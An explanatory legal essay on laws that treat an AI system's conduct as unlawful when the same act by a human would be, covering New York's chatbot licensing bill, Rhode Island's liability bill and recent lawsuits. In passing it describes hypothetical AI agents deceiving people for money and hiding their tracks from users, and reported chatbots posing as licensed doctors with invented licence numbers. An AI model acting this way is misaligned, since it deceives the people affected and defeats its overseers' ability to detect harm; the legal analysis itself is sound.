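# Regulating AI systems by asking what would be illegal if a human did it

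## What the technique is and how such a clause is built

A human-equivalence clause is a legal provision that classifies an AI system's conduct by how the law would treat the same conduct from a human. It is usually written as a conditional. For example, a clause might bar a chatbot from doing anything that would be a crime if a person did it, or require a company to pay for harm from its software if a person who behaved the same way would have committed a civil wrong. Since 2024, legislators in several American states have written such clauses into bills, some of which have become law, though many have not.

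The clauses respond to a gap in the law, where an act that would be unlawful for a person may have no lawbreaker if an AI system does it. Criminal and civil law address persons, and an AI system is not one. Corporations and states count as legal persons, but the law regulates them through the humans who act for them, as O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Law-Following AI*. Animals cannot break the law whatever they do, and software is in much the same position. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), an AI system is property under current law, so it holds no rights, bears no duties and therefore incurs no direct liability.

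In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn and found nobody to ticket. The department wrote in a post, reported by Newsday, that its citation books had no box for "robot". The stakes are higher with AI agents, which are systems that send messages, spend money or run code with little human direction at each step. Such an agent can do much of what a person can do unlawfully through a computer.

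### The legal concepts behind the clauses

A crime is a wrong for which the state prosecutes and punishes the offender. Most crimes require both a forbidden act and a particular state of mind, called the mental element or mens rea. The Model Penal Code, a template for many American criminal codes, distinguishes the mental states of purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. Some torts, such as fraud, also have a mental element.

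Negligence is the tort of causing harm by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. Courts examine that failure narrowly. According to a post from the Institute for Law & AI, after a car crash they consider whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the benefits of driving a heavy SUV justified the extra danger to others. Strict liability makes the defendant's care irrelevant. For example, the law professor Gabriel Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger owes compensation to the people they injure, even after taking reasonable precautions.

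Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, liable for a wrong committed by another, typically an employee. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, notes that an AI system without legal duties cannot commit a tort, so strictly speaking there is no wrong for which the company behind it could be vicariously liable. The ordinary law of agency, under which one person acts on another's behalf, does not solve this problem either. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents in the common-law sense.

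### Six parts of a clause

The wording of human-equivalence clauses varies a good deal, but a complete one has six parts. They are easiest to see in a short example, which is invented:

> If an AI agent takes an action that would be theft by deception under the Penal Code had an adult human of sound mind taken it, the deployer shall compensate the victim. The court shall presume the required state of mind if a human who acted the same way in similar circumstances would have had it, unless the deployer proves otherwise. The deployer has a defence if a user deliberately caused the action.

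The deployer is whoever uses the system or offers it to others. This clause does not apply to the developer, meaning whoever trains or fine-tunes the model.

| Part | Words in the invented clause | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| AI conduct covered | "an AI agent takes an action" | Which systems and which outputs count |
| Imagined human | "an adult human of sound mind" | Whom the court puts in the system's place |
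| Borrowed law | "theft by deception under the Penal Code" | Which existing rules supply the standard |
| Mental element | "shall presume the required state of mind" | How a court handles a state of mind that software may lack |
| Party who answers | "the deployer" | Who faces the claim |
| Sanction and defences | "shall compensate the victim"; "a defence if a user deliberately caused the action" | What follows, and what excuses |

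Suppose a letting company manages 4,000 flats and deploys an AI agent to answer applicants and collect deposits. The agent's instructions are to collect as many deposits as possible by the end of the month. The agent writes to an applicant that a certain flat is available and takes a $900 deposit. A minute earlier, it had searched the company's records, which show that another tenant signed a lease on that flat the week before. No employee saw the message. The company keeps the deposit under a no-refund term.

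The clause covers the conduct because an AI agent sent the message and took the payment. The court then imagines an adult of sound mind doing the same job, in effect a letting clerk, and applies the penal code, which defines theft by deception roughly as obtaining someone's property by purposely creating a false impression. The agent created a false impression and obtained the applicant's money, so the remaining question is whether it did so purposely. A clerk who had just read that the flat was gone, and wrote a minute later that it was free, would almost certainly have meant to mislead, so the court presumes the same of the agent. The company could rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that a fault in the search tool had returned the wrong record. If it cannot, it owes the applicant $900 as the deployer. Its one defence fails because the applicant was the only user involved and did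 nothing to cause the false message.

Small changes in wording would reverse this result. Without the presumption, the applicant would have to prove that a piece of software meant to deceive. If the clause said "developer" instead of "deployer", the firm that trained the model would pay while the letting company kept the deposit. If the clause didn't name a responsible party, the court could find that something equivalent to theft had happened but would have nobody to order to repay the money.

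### Three jobs

Legislators use the comparison for different purposes. The simplest is to prohibit conduct. New York's *Senate Bill 7263* (2025), which Senator Gonzalez introduced on 7 April, would prohibit a chatbot's proprietor from letting it give responses or take actions that would be unlicensed professional practice "if taken by a natural person". Another is to assign liability for harm. Rhode Island's *H 8052* (2026), dated 27 February, would make developers liable for certain injuries when the system's conduct would be a tort or crime if an adult human did it.

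In the remaining use, the comparison sets a threshold for safety duties. Under California's *SB 53*, which became law in 2025, the catastrophic risks that large developers must plan for include conduct that would amount to certain crimes "if the conduct had been committed by a human". The second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted by O'Keefe and colleagues, used a similar formula. It listed "lawlessness" among the model propensities that providers should consider, and defined the word partly by reference to "legal duties that would be imposed on similarly situated persons".

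The importance of each part of a clause depends on the clause's purpose. A court applies a liability clause after someone has been harmed, and the outcome may depend on the mental element. A threshold clause can mostly be applied before anything has happened, because a developer can assess the risk that its model will steal without anyone having to decide what the model intended in a particular case. In a prohibition, the choice of borrowed law matters most, because a company needs to know in advance what it must prevent. A bill can also combine these purposes, as the New York bill does by pairing its prohibition with a right to sue for damages.

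### How the technique differs from its neighbours

The most conservative alternative is to apply existing law to the humans involved and leave the system's conduct unclassified. Ayres and Balkin take this approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They warn that liability based on intention might immunise the use of AI programs, so they propose objective standards of conduct for the people and companies that design, deploy, offer and use the technology. In the letting case, a court taking this approach would examine whether the company was careless in giving the agent such an instruction, and a company that had tested and supervised its agent well might owe nothing. Under the invented clause, the company's care is irrelevant. The two approaches can therefore give opposite answers on identical facts, although under both, any liability falls on a person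 or a company.

Legal personhood would go much further by giving the AI system itself rights and duties. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that no AI system has this status and identifies enforcement as the main obstacle, since software has no body to imprison and no feelings for a penalty to affect. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that if a court punished one instance of an agent, the user could open a new chat window and repeat the offence. Older kinds of non-human legal person avoided this problem. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers with legal personality have all acted through human officeholders whom the law can locate, question, prosecute and replace. A human-equivalence clause makes a named human or company answerable without changing the AI system's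 legal status. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) defend a related approach, in which courts attribute an agent's conduct to those responsible for it. They conclude that this serves the practical functions of personhood without the "normative freight".

O'Keefe and colleagues take a position in between. They would impose legal duties on AI agents without granting them rights, so that an agent could literally break the law. O'Keefe calls this the Actual Approach and contrasts it with the Fictive Approach, under which "that AI violated the law" is shorthand for "a human who did that would have violated the law". The Fictive Approach is the human-equivalence technique. He prefers the Actual Approach, partly because vicarious liability could then rest on a wrong the agent actually committed. This objection to the Fictive Approach is strong when a clause only labels conduct as illegal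 and relies on other doctrines to determine who is liable, but it has little force when the clause names the liable party.

Legislators can also write rules for AI directly, without comparing it to a human. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk, published a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm from their models. A victim would not have to prove negligence, a defect or an absence of human control. A companion bill on product liability treats the developer as the manufacturer of its model and rules out the defence that the model "acted on its own". Direct rules can also impose duties that have no human counterpart, such as requiring chatbots to disclose that they are chatbots. No human could violate such a rule, so, as O'Keefe observes, the comparison with a human cannot be applied.

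States have made this choice differently in traffic law. Arizona and Texas let police cite a robotaxi much as they would a human driver, according to Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*. California's AB 1777 instead created a special "notice of noncompliance". The Teamsters union objects to it because a human driver would get a ticket for the same illegal U-turn.

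### Drafting ancestors

Federal law on young offenders already uses this conditional form. Section 5031 of Title 18 of the United States Code (2023) defines juvenile delinquency as a violation of federal law by a person under eighteen "which would have been a crime if committed by an adult". Congress adopted those words in 1974. Under this test, the act and the federal offence stay the same, and only the actor's age changes. The legal consequences differ from those of an adult prosecution. Delinquency proceedings require no grand jury indictment, public trial or jury, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Juvenile Delinquents and Federal Criminal Law*. A finding of delinquency determines a status and is not a criminal conviction, according to federal decisions collected by the law firm Norton Tooby.

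The wording closely resembles that of the AI clauses, but the substance is less similar. A sixteen-year-old has his own intentions and answers for the act himself. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Juvenile Delinquency Code*, prosecutors can ask the court to try a juvenile of fifteen or older as an adult for some offences, an option that doesn't exist for an AI system.

The Assimilative Crimes Act, section 13 of Title 18, covers land such as military bases, where federal law governs but contains no complete list of crimes. Anyone who does something there that Congress has not made punishable, but that "would be punishable if committed or omitted within the jurisdiction of the State" surrounding the land, is guilty of a like offence and faces a like punishment. This test changes only the place, keeping the person, the act and the state of mind the same. The offence becomes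 federal, and its details come from state law.

The 1909 version of this statute adopted state law "now in force", so it did not cover later changes, and Congress had to move the cut-off date forward in 1933, 1935 and 1940. The 1948 revision dropped the date, so federal courts could apply "the same measuring stick" as the neighbouring state, including later amendments. The Supreme Court upheld this in *United States v. Sharpnack*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Assimilative Crimes Act, 18 U.S.C. § 13* notes that the Act does not cover the penal provisions of state regulatory schemes, or administrative penalties such as the suspension of a driving licence. A drafter who borrows "any crime" for an AI clause should expect disputes over both the date and the breadth of the borrowed law.

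Statutes on suing the government are closer to the AI case in one respect, because the defendant is not a human being. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows claims where the United States, "if a private person", would be liable under local law. In *United States v. Olson* (2005), injured miners blamed negligent federal inspectors, and the court of appeals had held that mine inspection has no private counterpart. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The Act's wording is "like circumstances", which need not be identical, and a court must look "further afield" for an analogy. The Supreme Court had earlier compared the Coast Guard, which had neglected a lighthouse, to a private person who undertakes to warn others of danger and does so carelessly. Britain's *Crown Proceedings Act 1947* also specifies what kind of person to imagine, making the Crown liable in tort as if it were "a private person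 of full age and capacity".

In all of these statutes, though, humans did the acts in question. The British Act even bars a claim over a Crown servant's conduct unless the servant would also have been liable. None of these statutes required a court to attribute a state of mind to something that may have had none, so the AI clauses have little precedent on that point.

### The case for the technique, and a general doubt

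The technique's main attraction is its familiarity. Judges and juries already work with theft, fraud and negligence, and O'Keefe, although he prefers another approach, concedes that the comparison needs no new legal category. The comparison also matches ordinary speech, since people who say a chatbot infringed a copyright probably mean that a person who did the same would have infringed it. Lawyers reason this way about immunity too, and can discuss whether an act of the King of England was lawful even though he may be immune from prosecution.

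Borrowing also means the legislature doesn't have to write a new list of harms. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, imagines a founder who hands a start-up's work to several AI agents. One scrapes websites, perhaps in breach of their terms of service. Another builds a prototype from patent databases and may infringe someone's rights, while a third writes investor forecasts that could amount to fraudulent misrepresentation. A statute specific to AI would have to foresee each of these, whereas a clause that borrows contract, patent and fraud law covers them all and stays current as those laws change.

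Another argument is that if a company is liable for what its clerks do but not for what its software does, it gains by replacing the clerks. O'Keefe and colleagues quote Ayres and Balkin for the principle that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent". The principle is persuasive, but it supports more than one remedy. Ayres and Balkin use it to argue for holding companies to objective standards, and strict liability would also remove the advantage of replacing people with software.

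The general objection is that the clauses mostly leave the imagined human's traits undefined. "A natural person" could be an expert or a novice, and "an adult human of sound mind" specifies only age and sanity. O'Keefe regards this as the strongest objection to the technique. He writes that AI agents may soon read the equivalent of dozens of books a day with perfect recall, or copy themselves, deal with hundreds of people at once and erase their own memories. Judges and jurors would then have to decide whether something no human could have done would have been unlawful for a human to do. The lighthouse case suggests that courts can find rough analogies for unfamiliar activities, but it helps less with unfamiliar abilities, because the people who kept the light had ordinary human abilities.

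This doubt arises even in the letting agent's case. Suppose the agent had not searched for the flat a minute before, and the lease was one of 4,000 records in the company's database. A human clerk could honestly have missed the lease, and an honest mistake is not theft. But if the imagined clerk has the agent's access and powers of recall, as in a test that O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest for crimes by AI agents, the mistake is much harder to believe. The invented clause does not specify which clerk the court should imagine, although the outcome over the $900 depends on that choice.

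## Professional licences: chatbots as unlicensed practitioners

Licensing rules depend less on the actor's state of mind than any other law that human-equivalence clauses borrow. A person who treats patients or advises clients without a licence breaks these rules even if he means well and his advice is sound. A legislature that extends them to chatbots can therefore mostly avoid asking what a chatbot intends. New York's S7263, an unusually broad attempt to do this, covers lawyers and the professions under thirteen articles of the state's Education Law, from medicine and nursing to engineering and architecture. The Senate rewrote the bill in May 2026, and the two versions borrow the same statutes but prohibit quite different things.

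### What the law requires of people

Section 6512 of the Education Law makes it a felony to practise a licensed profession, or offer to, without authorisation. Someone who diagnoses illnesses and prescribes for them commits this offence even if they admit to having no medical training. Section 6513 makes it a misdemeanour to use a protected professional title without authorisation, which includes putting the title on a business card, even if the person never has a client.

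The rules for lawyers are in article 15 of the Judiciary Law. In Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), Oliver Roberts, a law professor and practising lawyer, writes that the article's main provision, section 478, forbids "any natural person" to practise as an attorney, render legal services or claim to be entitled to practise without admission and registration. People may still represent themselves.

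Article 15 does not define legal practice in any detail, so the courts have had to. In the best-known New York case, the New York County Lawyers' Association took Norman Dacey, an estate planner who was not a lawyer, to court over his 1965 book *How to Avoid Probate!* The book contained blank forms for trusts and wills, with instructions for filling them in. An intermediate appeals court agreed that he was practising law. In 1967 the state's highest court reversed that decision and adopted the reasoning of the lower court's dissenting judge that the essence of legal practice is "the representation and the advising of a particular person in a particular situation". Dacey had never met his readers and had no relationship of trust with them. He had told the public how he thought the law worked and left each reader to apply it.

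The test therefore depends on how closely an adviser fits the advice to one person's facts, so a sentence that is only information in a book can be legal practice when an adviser says it to a client. Chatbots fall between the two. Like a book, a chatbot is a product that a company offers to everyone, and no human adviser knows the reader. But it also answers one person's question about her own circumstances, as an adviser would.

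### How a rule about qualifications becomes a ban

The 2025 text of S7263 compares the chatbot with "a natural person" and doesn't specify whether that person has a licence. A licensed person could lawfully give almost any professional advice, so the clause makes sense only if the person is unlicensed. An unlicensed person can study, pass the examinations and apply for a licence, but New York has no procedure for admitting software to the bar or registering it as a nurse. A rule that determines which people may carry on an activity therefore prohibits chatbots from carrying it on at all, however well they perform it.

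The bill's sponsors seem to have wanted this result. *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026) quotes their aim that "professional advice is provided only by human professionals". There is a reasonable case for this aim, because even a chatbot that passed every medical examination would lack the other safeguards that come with a licence. A board can suspend a careless doctor, patients know where to complain, and the doctor has a career to lose.

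A legislature could protect patients from bad software without a ban, for example by requiring testing, insurance or official approval before release. Such rules cannot be derived from the comparison with a human, because no human needs approval as a product. Without them, the 2025 text would treat a chatbot that was more accurate than most doctors the same as one that invented dosages, and the ban's drawbacks would grow as the systems improved.

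### The two versions of S7263

The bill began in the Assembly, the legislature's lower house, in March 2025. The first draft, reproduced on the page for the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025), combined the human comparison with a flat ban on "any medical or psychological advice". Senator Kristen Gonzalez's April 2025 version dropped the flat ban, listed the professions and added lawyers. The table compares the New York State Senate's April 2025 text with the amended version, 7263-A.

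| | S7263 (April 2025) | 7263-A (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited conduct | Any "substantive response, information, or advice", or any action, that would be unlicensed practice by a natural person | Impersonating a real or fictitious practitioner in a way that would break the same laws if a natural person did it |
| Borrowed law | Education Law 6512 and 6513; Judiciary Law article 15 | The same |
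| Company's state of mind | Must not "permit" the conduct | Must not "knowingly permit" it; the law presumes it knows that a chatbot cannot lawfully practise |
| Who answers | The "proprietor", including government bodies | The "operator", including affiliates and beneficial owners; no mention of government bodies |
| Telling users it is a chatbot | Required, but no defence | Required, but no defence |
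| Misuse by the user | No defence | Defence if the user intentionally circumvented the terms of service or safeguards |
| Enforcement | Private suits for actual damages, plus legal costs if the violation was wilful | Attorney general may seek an injunction, up to $15,000 a day and other remedies |

Both versions exempt developers that only license their technology to the company running the chatbot.

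The amendment's biggest change is to the prohibited conduct. Under the 2025 text, a chatbot could be practising medicine even if it stated in every message that it was not a doctor. Under the 2026 text, the company breaks the law only if the chatbot pretends to be a practitioner in a way that would be unlawful for a human. This should protect obvious fiction. An actor who plays a surgeon in a film is not illegally using a doctor's title, so by the same reasoning a company should not be liable when its chatbot plays a surgeon in a murder mystery.

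The intermediate draft of the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), numbered 6545-B, already banned impersonation, but the word "knowingly" and the defence for misuse by users were added later. The draft also presumed that operators know a chatbot cannot lawfully practise. In the final version, this presumption prevents a company from pleading ignorance of licensing law, but does not, on its face, establish that the company knew what its chatbot was claiming to be. The attorney general would probably still have to prove that, which could be difficult for a site where users create the characters.

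The amended bill also does not match its title, which still refers to "liability for damages caused by a chatbot". In March 2026, Gonzalez (2026) wrote in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* that people should have the right to seek damages if a chatbot calls itself a doctor or lawyer and gives bad advice, but the May amendment removed the private right to sue. A court could perhaps order compensation under the "other remedies" provision in a case brought by the attorney general, but an injured user could not start that case.

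Neither version is law. StateScoop reported that a Senate committee approved the original text 6–0 in February 2026. According to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), the Senate amended the bill on 26 May and sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June, the last recorded action. The identical Assembly bill reached third reading, the stage before a final vote, on 1 June. The Senate bill took nearly the same path in 2025, reaching third reading in May and the Rules Committee in June. The legislature's two-year session runs through the end of 2026, after which a sponsor would have to reintroduce the bill.

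New York did enact a different chatbot law, which restricts how companion chatbots may behave with children under eighteen. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*), and it takes effect on 1 January.

### A tenant with an eviction notice

Suppose a tenant in Queens owes two months' rent. Her landlord sends a written demand that gives her ten days to pay or leave, although New York law requires fourteen. She pastes the notice into a chatbot on a tenants' advice website and asks how to answer it.

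The chatbot might reply in general terms, explaining that a landlord must serve a demand, wait fourteen days and then go to court, and listing the usual defences and the addresses of free legal clinics. The Dacey rule allows anyone to print this information in a leaflet, so neither version of the bill prohibits the reply.

Suppose instead that the chatbot reads her notice, tells her it is four days short, advises her to raise this in court and drafts the document for her to file. An unlicensed neighbour who did all this would be advising a particular person in a particular situation. Under the 2025 text, the website has broken the law. But the text relies entirely on suits for actual damages, so if the advice is right, it has probably caused no loss and the law is unlikely to be enforced. If the chatbot misreads a date and she loses her home because of it, she can sue the website for her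 loss, and telling her that she was talking to software is no defence. The text gives the right to sue to "a person", which need not mean the user, so the landlord might try to recover the cost of responding to baseless filings.

The 2026 text would not cover this reply, even if the advice were terrible, because the chatbot never posed as a lawyer. If the reply opened with "As a tenants' attorney admitted in New York", and the website knowingly permitted that claim, the attorney general could act against the website even if the tenant came to no harm. The tenant would have to rely on other law, such as negligence or consumer protection.

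She might also have asked the chatbot to pretend to be her lawyer. The website has a defence if she intentionally got around its terms or safeguards to get that answer, but not if it had no relevant terms or safeguards.

### The sponsor's case and its critics

Gonzalez bases her argument on a direct comparison with humans. A person who gives harmful medical advice while posing as a doctor faces criminal liability, she writes, and "the same standard should apply" to chatbots that invent licences. She points to documented cases of chatbots giving users false medical licence numbers. She adds that people could still ask chatbots for general information and advice, as long as the chatbot didn't present itself as a licensed professional, and that professionals could still consult AI in their work.

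This did not describe the text before the Senate when she published it in March 2026. That text could apply even if a chatbot made no false claim to a licence, and a week later Roberts made this mismatch his main objection. He proposed a narrow law against false claims of licensure or of review by a human professional. The Senate's May amendment brought the bill much closer to that proposal, so much of the criticism from early 2026 no longer applies to it.

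One criticism was that the 2025 text was vague. It did not define "substantive", and Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* predicted disputes over that word and over what counts as the "practice" of a profession. Roberts added that "permit" might mean anything from strict liability to deliberate design. Read literally, the text would also bar chatbots from giving a substantive response on any subject, because "if taken by a natural person" qualifies only "action". The law firms that analysed the bill sensibly did not read it that way.

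Some of this vagueness was already in licensing law, under which unlicensed people have always had to guess where information ends and practice begins. An operator can also design its software to stay within the boundary. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* describes a threshold between legal information and legal practice that software should not cross. But a cautious company facing damages suits would probably make its software stop well short of what the law allows. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?* raises a further problem with chatbots in patient portals, where a licensed professional remains involved but the software still gives patients tailored information. The 2025 text had no exception for these chatbots.

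Roberts also rejects the comparison itself. He considers it unworkable for courts to pretend that a machine is a human lawyer, and wants the legislature to regulate AI on its own terms. This objection is weaker, because courts already compare the federal government to a hypothetical person in tort cases, and here they would only have to imagine a person without a licence. The difficulty for the tenant's website is deciding whether a reply amounts to legal practice, and a legislature writing a rule for AI would have to decide that too.

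The loss of access to advice is a more serious concern. Roberts expects the burden to fall mostly on people who represent themselves because they can't afford a lawyer, while lawyers gain from the loss of cheaper competitors. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18 percent of court filings by people without lawyers. Kalish also shows that restrictions on legal practice have varied widely. In 1841 an Illinois court ruled that an unlicensed agent could not sign a litigant's brief, a rule it saw as protecting litigants from the mistakes of "pretenders". A year later New Hampshire gave every citizen over twenty-one the right to practise law.

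Supporters can answer that bad advice doesn't help people who can't afford a lawyer, and that it burdens their opponents and the courts. But the 2025 text prohibited tailored advice whether it was good or bad, and the sponsors offered no evidence that a tenant with no other help would be better off without the chatbot's advice.

The free-speech objection starts from the fact that legal and medical advice is largely words. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the US Supreme Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with less constitutional protection, but accepted that states may regulate professional conduct even when this incidentally restricts speech. The closest case to the tenant's is *Upsolve v. James*, about a non-profit that wanted to train volunteers without law degrees to advise New Yorkers sued over debts. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that the state's rules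 on unauthorised practice, as applied to those volunteers, regulated speech but not on the basis of its content, so the state had to meet only an intermediate standard of review.

New York could argue that a chatbot has no free-speech rights of its own. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Even if New York won that argument, the free-speech objection would remain, because users have an interest in receiving information and companies have an interest in publishing it. The 2025 text bans tailored advice and provides no way to get a licence, so it restricts more speech than the rule for humans on which it is based. That makes it vulnerable even under the intermediate standard. The 2026 text is much safer, because falsely claiming to hold a licence is close to fraud,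 which states may punish.

Even some supporters of the bill have criticised its breadth. The New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), written by its committee on AI, backed the bill in January but recommended starting with professions where health, safety or constitutional rights are most at stake. The committee doubted that one rule could work for both optometry and land surveying. The May amendment did not change the list of professions.

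### Rules in other states

Most other states with laws on this subject cover only health care, and often only mental health. Some of these laws restrict what a chatbot can claim about itself, while others restrict the service it provides.

California's AB 489, signed in October 2025, mainly restricts claims about who is giving medical advice. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* explains that the law extends existing rules on unlicensed health care. It bars chatbots from suggesting that they are licensed medical providers, according to International Business Times UK. Existing rules reserve titles and phrases such as "M.D." for licence holders, and AB 489 makes them enforceable against companies that develop or deploy AI systems using such terms. It also prohibits implying that a licensed human is providing the advice. A California chatbot can therefore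 discuss symptoms, provided it does not appear to be a doctor or to be passing on a doctor's advice.

Tennessee's SB 1580 (2026) also regulates claims by prohibiting companies from advertising or representing that an AI system is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional.

Nevada's AB 406 (2025) goes further with a human-equivalence clause. Besides restricting what companies may claim, it prohibits them from offering a system programmed to provide a service that would be professional mental or behavioural health care if a natural person provided it. New York's 2025 text is similar, but the word "programmed" in Nevada's makes the system's design matter, so one stray reply from a general-purpose chatbot is less likely to break the law. Illinois's HB 1806 (2025) reaches a similar result without the comparison to a human. It prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including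 through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative and supporting tasks, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own.

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Nevada, Illinois, Tennessee, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont. "Ban" is a little misleading for a law like SB 1580, which restricts how a company describes its product. The law firm Dechert considered the original S7263 riskier for some companies than comparable state laws because it covered so many professions and let individuals sue.

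### The lawsuits of 2026

Regulators and private plaintiffs have already acted under existing law. On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets users create and talk to chatbot characters. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." When he said he felt sad, empty and tired, the chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. He asked whether it could judge if medication might help, and it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

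Pennsylvania is relying on its ordinary Medical Practice Act, under which a court can stop unlicensed practice without proof that anyone was hurt. Because the Act applies to "any person" and a chatbot has no legal status, the state accuses the company, Character Technologies, of practising medicine unlawfully by allowing a character to present itself to the public as a licensed doctor. *Multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) found that chatbots on five other sites also gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted.

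Emilie is the kind of chatbot that the 2026 text of New York's bill targets, but Character.AI could argue that it didn't know about this one until the state complained, since users have created more than eighteen million characters on the site. If a user had built Emilie in breach of the site's terms, the company might also invoke the defence for circumvention. The bill does not specify whether the user who evades the safeguards must be the same one who later talks to the character. If they can be different people, the defence could excuse much of what happens on a site built around user-made characters.

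The main test case for legal advice is *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, which an insurer filed in federal court in Chicago in March 2026. As Kalish recounts the allegations, a woman who had settled a disability claim showed ChatGPT her lawyer's letters and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and ChatGPT said he had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to produce more than sixty filings, including one with an invented citation. Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract, abuse of process and unlicensed practice of law. The insurer wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI hit with lawsuit claiming ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed lawyer*.

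OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and is a tool that the woman was entitled to use in representing herself, according to the filing quoted in The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). Kalish thinks the case would be "open-and-shut" if an unlicensed friend had given her the same help. The case was still pending in October, and its outcome may also depend on which statute the insurer chose. Kalish considers Illinois's 1917 law against corporations practising law the obvious fit, but Nippon Life relied on the older law for unlicensed individuals.

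A human-equivalence clause would defeat the argument that ChatGPT is not a person, since its purpose is to make that fact irrelevant. Whether it would help the insurer depends on the wording. Under a law like New York's 2025 text, the insurer could argue that it was "a person" with actual damages because it spent money answering the filings. Under the 2026 text, the insurer would have no claim, because only the attorney general can sue and the reported allegations are about ChatGPT's advice rather than it posing as a lawyer.

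As reported, several lawsuits over ChatGPT's medical advice mainly concern the danger of the advice, which a rule against impersonation would not address. In May the family of a college student who died of an overdose sued OpenAI over advice on combining drugs. "If ChatGPT had been a person, it would be behind bars today," his mother said (Pain News Network, *Lawsuit Claims ChatGPT's 'Unlicensed Practice of Medicine' Led to Teen's Death*). In July a Florida pastor alleged negligence and unauthorised practice of medicine after a nearly fatal blood clot in the lung (MLex, *ChatGPT's advice led to nearly fatal health crisis*, 2026). In a later suit, parents allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

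All three suits are in California courts, and it is uncertain how much the licensing allegation adds to them, as New York's treatment of human defendants illustrates. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that a chiropractor's lack of a medical licence did not in itself prove that he had treated a patient carelessly. The legislature later made unlicensed medical practice initial evidence of negligence, which the defendant can try to rebut. Under the older rule, a patient harmed by a chatbot would still have to prove that the advice fell below a proper standard of care.

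## Injuries: liability when the same conduct by a person would be a tort

Rhode Island's H 8052 would extend the comparison with a human from the licensed professions to nearly all of tort law. Representative Lauren Carson and three colleagues introduced it on 27 February 2026, and it has not become law. The bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), would make developers pay for injuries that their AI systems cause, however careful the developers were. The rule would apply when the system's conduct would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime "if undertaken by an adult human of sound mind". It would not apply if a user or an intermediary was to blame for the conduct.

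### The gap Weil wants to close

The bill grew out of a 2025 proposal that law professor Gabriel Weil helped design. Weil is concerned with cases in which an innocent user's AI system injures an innocent stranger. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) describes someone who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent finds that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities. It also covers its tracks, so even a careful user would neither prevent nor discover the thefts.

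The user has done nothing wrong and, in Weil's view, should not have to pay. The victims could sue the developer for negligence, but they would have to identify a specific precaution that would have stopped the thefts and that the developer failed to take, and there may not be one. Weil told Rhode Island legislators in *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil* (2025) that courts would probably check whether a developer had used well-established safety practices and alignment techniques, which are methods for making a model behave as intended. Leading researchers believe that powerful future systems will need better techniques. A developer could therefore adopt every accepted technique, release a system that still steals, and not be liable for negligence.

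Weil thinks product liability would add little. It applies to commercial sellers of products, so it may not cover a model that a company gives away or provides as a service. Its strictest rule concerns manufacturing defects, where one unit differs from its design, but these are rare in software because copies are so accurate. For other defects, the victim must show that a safer design was available at a reasonable cost or that the seller gave an inadequate warning. Both tests resemble negligence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) likewise reports that "strict" product liability has moved towards a negligence standard for design and warnings.

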